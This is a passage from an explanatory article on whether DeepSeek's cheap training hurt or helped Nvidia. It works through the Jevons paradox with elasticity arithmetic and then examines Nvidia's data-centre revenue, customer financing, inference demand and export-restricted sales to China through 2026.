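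Some coverage put more weight on competition, including NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* and Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), which was written while the shares were still falling. Competition was a separate danger for Nvidia because its customers included the US companies that DeepSeek had just caught up with, and a customer that loses sales to a cheap rival may be unable to pay for chips it still wants.

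Investors panicked over a poor comparison. DeepSeek's figure covered the rent for a single training run, while the budgets that worried them were for whole data centres, which would train many models and serve customers for years.

Nvidia replied the same day, praising DeepSeek's work as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", which means letting a model do more calculation while it answers. It added that inference needs large numbers of Nvidia GPUs. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, cited the Jevons paradox on social media and wrote that AI use would soar as the technology became more efficient. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay two days later that AI companies put such savings into training better models and end up spending more.

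All three stood to gain from being believed. Nvidia sells the chips, Microsoft was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres, and Amodei's essay argued for keeping export controls on China. That doesn't make them wrong, but none of them gave figures for how much demand would grow.

The paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, a British economist. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's total use of coal, because steam power had become cheap enough for mines and factories that could not afford it before. Jevons described one resource in one period, and many efficiency gains do reduce total use. Whether total use rises or falls depends on how strongly buyers respond to the lower price.

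### The arithmetic of a tenfold price cut

Economists call this response the elasticity of demand, e. If e is 1.2, a price cut of 1% raises the quantity that buyers want by about 1.2%. With the same elasticity at every price,

number of training runs = k × (cost per run)^(−e)

where k stands for everything else that affects demand. Total spending is the number of runs multiplied by the cost of each:

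total spending = k × (cost per run)^(1 − e)

When the cost falls, spending therefore rises only if e is greater than 1. The table shows this for an invented market of 100 runs, where the cost of each run falls from $50 million to $5 million.

| | Runs | Cost per run | Total spending | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 100 | $50 million | $5.0 billion | – |
| After, with e = 1.2 | 1,585 | $5 million | $7.9 billion | +58% |
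| After, with e = 1 | 1,000 | $5 million | $5.0 billion | None |
| After, with e = 0.8 | 631 | $5 million | $3.2 billion | −37% |

With an elasticity of 0.8, developers would train more than six times as many models, and many of those developers would be new to the market. Chipmakers would still lose more than a third of their training sales. News of new entrants is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia benefits.

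The middle case, e = 1, describes a company with a fixed budget. If it has $50 million and the cost of training a model falls to a tenth, it can train ten times as many models or one much larger one, and it spends $50 million either way. Amodei's argument goes further because it assumes that better results also persuade investors to raise the budget.

A tenfold cut is also the largest in the range for DeepSeek's method. The cut was only 1.6-fold compared with Qwen2.5 72B, which would raise spending by about 10% if the elasticity were 1.2 and lower it by about 9% if it were 0.8.

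Nvidia also has to keep its share of whatever developers spend. Suppose it started with 90% of the market for training chips and fell to 60% as entrants chose other vendors. In the favourable case of the table, its revenue would rise by only

1.58 × 0.60 ÷ 0.90 − 1 ≈ 5%

although the market had grown by 58%.

### Nvidia's sales since the fall

The collapse in demand that investors feared did not happen. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, about three times its data-centre revenue in the quarter of the share fall. Since spring 2026 the company has split this revenue by two customer groups. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and the other group covers specialised AI clouds, industry, governments and ordinary companies.

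| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Hyperscale | Other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | ≈$35.6 billion | – | – |
| April 2025 | $39.1 billion | $22.3 billion | $16.9 billion |
| July 2025 | $41.1 billion | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | ≈$35.1 billion | ≈$16.1 billion |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | – | – |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion |
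| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion |

The figures come from Nvidia's results and, for the latest split, from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Figures marked ≈ are calculated from growth rates. The results for the two January quarters predate the split.

If cheap training had quickly brought in new buyers, the last column should have grown during 2025. Instead it stayed at $16 billion to $17 billion for three quarters, and all of the growth came from the hyperscale companies, which could already afford to train large models. Sales to other customers then almost tripled within a year. DeepSeek may still have had an influence, since the delay could be explained by the long time it takes to build data centres and by Nvidia's loss of sales in China in the same months.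 But the timing doesn't support the idea that V3 set off a rush of new buyers.

The largest buyers of computing power did not cut their spending after the share fall. Meta had announced capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025 three days before it, and within two weeks after it Alphabet announced about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. In early 2026, Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion and Amazon about $200 billion. These budgets also cover buildings, warehouses and the companies' own chips, so only part of the money reaches Nvidia.

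Nvidia also has not had to lower its prices much to sell so many chips. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the latest quarter, up from 73.4% a year earlier. The company expects 71% to 72% in the following quarter.

Nvidia's networking sales have grown faster than its chip sales. In the quarter to April 2026, it sold $14.8 billion of data-centre networking equipment, 199% more than a year earlier, while revenue from computing products rose by 77%. Networking's share of data-centre revenue rose from about 13% to 20%. Large mixture-of-experts models, which constantly send tokens between chips, are a plausible reason. Another is that Nvidia has moved to selling complete racks, which include the links whether or not the buyer trains such a model.

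### Why this growth doesn't prove Jevons right

Elasticity measures how buyers respond to price when nothing else changes, but much else has changed since January 2025. Reasoning models generate long chains of text before they answer, and agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, generate even more. The leading AI companies have also raced to outspend one another. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, four months before R1, so much of this would have happened without DeepSeek.

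A rough calculation shows how little the revenue figures reveal about elasticity. Assume that training became ten times cheaper and that Nvidia's revenue, which grew by a factor of 3.02, moved in line with total spending. The implied elasticity then depends entirely on how much growth the other causes would have produced by themselves:

e = 1 + log₁₀(3.02 ÷ growth from other causes)

| Growth from other causes alone | Implied elasticity |
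|---|---|
| None | 1.48 |
| 2 times | 1.18 |
| 3 times | 1.00 |
| 4 times | 0.88 |

If reasoning models, agents and competition would have quadrupled Nvidia's sales without cheaper training, then cheaper training has held sales down. Nobody can observe what sales would have been without it, so the revenue figures fit both Nadella's view and that of the investors who sold on 27 January.

Shortages make the figures even harder to interpret. When Nvidia reported results in November 2025, cloud providers had sold out of GPU capacity and the chips already installed were fully in use, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. The summary lists power, financing, memory and chip manufacturing as constraints. When buyers are already waiting for chips, a moderate drop in demand shortens the queue without reducing sales. Nvidia still reported supply constraints in August 2026. It had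 raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, and by October they had reached $390 billion. If demand weakened, Nvidia would have much larger obligations than it had in January 2025.

New developers who train at V3's scale could not account for the growth in any case. At the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a B300, the chips for a cluster of 2,048 would cost

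2,048 × $40,000 ≈ $82 million

Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue is now about $72 billion higher than when the shares fell. Newcomers would have had to buy almost 900 such clusters in a single quarter to account for that increase, and a cluster of B300s could train V3 considerably faster than DeepSeek's H800s did. Most of the extra revenue must come from much larger projects, or from running models instead of training them.

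### Training or running models?

Nvidia reports its sales by type of customer, not by whether the chips are used for training or inference, and a customer can switch most of them between the two overnight. In early 2024 the company estimated that inference had brought in about 40% of its data-centre revenue over the previous year. That was before reasoning models and agents, so the share is probably higher now.

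The operation counts explain why inference can catch up with training quickly. Of training's six operations for each active parameter and token, inference needs only the two in the forward pass. Running a model therefore uses as many operations as pre-training once it has processed

(6 ÷ 2) × training tokens = 3 × training tokens

For V4-Pro, which DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens, that comes to 99 trillion. A service that processed three trillion tokens a day would reach that total in 33 days. That rate is close to the low end of Cunningham's estimate of what DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascend chips could handle. The formula leaves out attention over long texts, which adds computation, and the reuse of stored results for repeated prompts, which reduces it.

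Even a sharp fall in spending on training need not reduce a chipmaker's total sales. If training brought in $60 of every $100 in revenue and inference $40, the 37% fall in the example above would cut training revenue to $38. Inference revenue would have to grow by 55%, to $62, to make up for it. But mixture of experts also makes inference cheaper, so inference revenue depends on how much demand rises as the price falls. Demand for inference is probably more elastic than demand for training, because customers can use more tokens without hiring engineers or collecting data, but this is a guess about their behaviour.

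### Are there really more buyers?

Nvidia says its business has become much less dependent on a few technology giants. In August 2026 its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said customers outside the hyperscale group would bring in about half of data-centre revenue (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business...*). In the latest quarter, those customers accounted for 44%.

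Nvidia (2026) explains in its filing for the quarter to July that part of that group's demand came from hyperscale companies renting capacity from AI clouds. If Microsoft rents GPUs from a smaller cloud company, the sale counts as revenue from "other customers", although Microsoft is ultimately paying for the chips. Nvidia also moved one company from this group to the hyperscale group during the quarter because that company's business had changed, and adjusted the earlier figures to match.

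US rules require companies to disclose any customer that accounts for 10% or more of revenue. Nvidia's list gives no clear trend:

| Period | Direct customers with 10% or more | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to July 2025 | 23% and 16% | 39% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 16% | 16% |
| Half-year to July 2025 | 20% and 15% | 35% |
| Half-year to July 2026 | 16%, 15% and 13% | 44% |

Nvidia's dependence on its biggest customers appears to have fallen in the quarterly figures but risen in the half-yearly ones. The longer periods are a better guide, because the timing of one large delivery can shift a customer's purchases from one quarter to the next. In the full financial year to January 2026, the two largest direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of revenue, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

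Many of Nvidia's direct customers are manufacturers that build servers for other companies to use, which is why customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for 28% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia's *Segment Information* estimates that 76% of data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the previous financial year was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia says some of its indirect customers each account for 10% or more of revenue. It also says that one "AI research and deployment company", a description OpenAI uses for itself, contributes a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from cloud providers.

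The buyers beyond the giants differ a great deal in what they want:

- AI clouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, buy accelerators to rent them out. Their own customers include AI laboratories and, as Nvidia's filing shows, hyperscale companies.
- Governments pay for national data centres, often to keep data and control within the country. Nvidia includes them in the same revenue line as private companies, so outsiders can't tell from the accounts how much they buy.
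- Ordinary companies mostly want to use models. Few of them have a reason to train one of V3's size.
- Start-ups buy a lot of computing power with their investors' money. Kress said that nearly 20 AI companies, including Cursor, Figma and Together AI, had annual revenue of more than $1 billion at their current rate, up from 13 two quarters earlier.

Kress also said that venture investors had put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026 and that start-ups spend roughly 70% of such funding on computing. That would be about $280 billion, well above the $164 billion that Nvidia earned from all data-centre customers in the six months to July. Much of the money must be spent later, or go towards other companies' chips, electricity and cloud providers' profits. A few big laboratories may also have raised most of it, which would make the total a poor guide to the number of new buyers.

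### Demand that Nvidia helps to finance

Some of the new buyers could not have bought as much without Nvidia's help. Nvidia writes in its July filing that AI clouds and model developers want more computing power than they can finance, because they lack long-term contracts and good credit ratings. In the same quarter, it began offering selected AI clouds an unusual deal in which they buy its equipment and it promises to rent the capacity, typically for six years. If another customer offers a better price, the cloud company can take the capacity back and rent it to them. Nvidia thus bears much of the risk that too few other customers rent the capacity.

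These promises totaled $36 billion by the end of July 2026, slightly less than one quarter's revenue from customers outside the hyperscale group. Nvidia had also invested $99 billion in other companies' shares and committed another $25 billion. After Kress became interim chief executive in November, she said such investments and guarantees would continue on the existing terms. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that she required customers to first secure their financing and put the computing power into operation.

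In the largest single arrangement, Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to guarantee part of the lease and power payments, up to $105 billion, for a site in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. The site will have 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment and, with few exceptions, will contain only Nvidia's products. Its first data centre should open in Nvidia's financial year 2029, so the deal can't have raised sales of the past two years. It does affect which chips OpenAI will use, because of Nvidia's financial backing rather than CUDA or faster hardware. A competitor with an equally good chip would also need the money to guarantee such a lease.

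Suppliers often finance their customers' purchases in industries with expensive equipment. This makes revenue a less reliable sign of what customers would buy without the financing, but it doesn't mean that the demand is false. Nvidia's unpaid customer bills rose from $38 billion to $63 billion in the first half of the financial year, partly because it gave some large customers with good credit longer to pay.

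### Training from scratch or adapting an open model

DeepSeek gave new developers a cheaper training method and a free trained model, and the model is more useful to most companies. Adapting V4-Pro with 100 billion tokens of a company's own text takes about 1/330 as many operations as pre-training it did, so 300 companies could do this and together use less computing power than DeepSeek used to pre-train the model once.

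Open models can therefore reduce spending on training even if training has become cheaper, because a company that might have built its own model now starts with someone else's. The elasticity formula leaves this out. It treats every training run as a separate purchase at the going price, but a finished open model is free. The 300 companies still need accelerators to run their adapted models, so demand moves from training to inference.

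Counting the organisations that train large models from scratch is an unreliable way to measure how many have entered, because the result depends on the threshold for "large". Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. But V3 took only about a third of that amount, V4-Pro falls just short of it, and Zyphra's models are far below. That threshold therefore excludes most of the developers whom a cheap method would attract, while a much lower one would include hundreds of small models that were never expensive to train.

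The newer developers whose chips are known used several vendors. Reflection used Nvidia chips and Meituan used Chinese ones, while Zyphra worked with AMD and the Shenzhen team with Huawei. These cases exaggerate the variety, because training on Nvidia chips is so common that few developers write papers about it. Kress described the AI start-ups as running "primarily on the Nvidia compute platform". Nvidia has a commercial interest in that claim, but it is consistent with these cases, in which the developers who used other chips had either close ties to a chipmaker or little access to Nvidia's products.

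Nvidia writes in the July filing that demand for open models promotes its products worldwide, but that these models could reduce demand for its products if developers mostly run them on competitors' platforms. That risk is real, since DeepSeek already uses Huawei chips to serve some of its own customers. In November 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the site where many developers download open models.

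### China, where governments decide

Nvidia's sales in China can't be used to test the Jevons argument, because the US and Chinese governments have determined most of what the company could sell there. After Washington ended sales of the H800 in October 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and orders to suppliers.

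The US government started to grant licences again that summer, but the large orders Nvidia had hoped for never came. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, which VectorShift's summary attributes to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Fortune reported that Nvidia described its sales of data-centre chips to China in that quarter as essentially nil. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, estimated that the company was missing a market worth about $50 billion a year.

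The next attempt involved a much better chip, the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. US President Donald Trump said after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 that he would allow sales to approved customers, and in January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications one by one. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia had to bring them to the United States for inspection before sending them to China, which let the US government collect a 25% tariff. Nvidia says it couldn't pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

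This time Beijing was the main obstacle. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on US technology. In the quarter to July 2026, shipments under the licences made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. They rose to $2.4 billion the following quarter, still about 2%. On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

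Nvidia announced the halt in H200 chip sales to China a week after the resignation of Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, and one day after Washington issued new export rules, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was changing the company's markets in major ways, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

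AsiaOne also repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, those chips would be worth $12 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales over the two quarters to October were at most about $3.3 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or the figure is too high.

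If the number is right, the stock in Hong Kong that China turned away would equal about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. Beijing was apparently willing to accept that shortage to give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. DeepSeek's efficient training may have made the decision easier, but DeepSeek complained in April 2026 that it didn't have enough high-end chips to serve V4-Pro cheaply.

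Nvidia still reported $7.9 billion in revenue from China in the quarter to July 2026, up from $4.0 billion a year earlier. This figure covers sales to every direct customer with headquarters in China or Hong Kong, wherever the products go and whoever uses them. Nvidia shipped less than $0.9 billion of Hopper chips to China in that quarter, so most of the $7.9 billion must have come from other products or from equipment that Chinese companies bought for use elsewhere.

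For the quarter to January 2027, Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion without any sales of data-centre computing products to China. By Huang's estimate, the full Chinese market would add $12.5 billion a quarter, or about 12% of current data-centre revenue. The loss is probably smaller while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can use some of the same memory and manufacturing capacity for customers elsewhere. The loss would grow if supply caught up with demand, and by then Chinese developers would have spent years writing their software for other chips.
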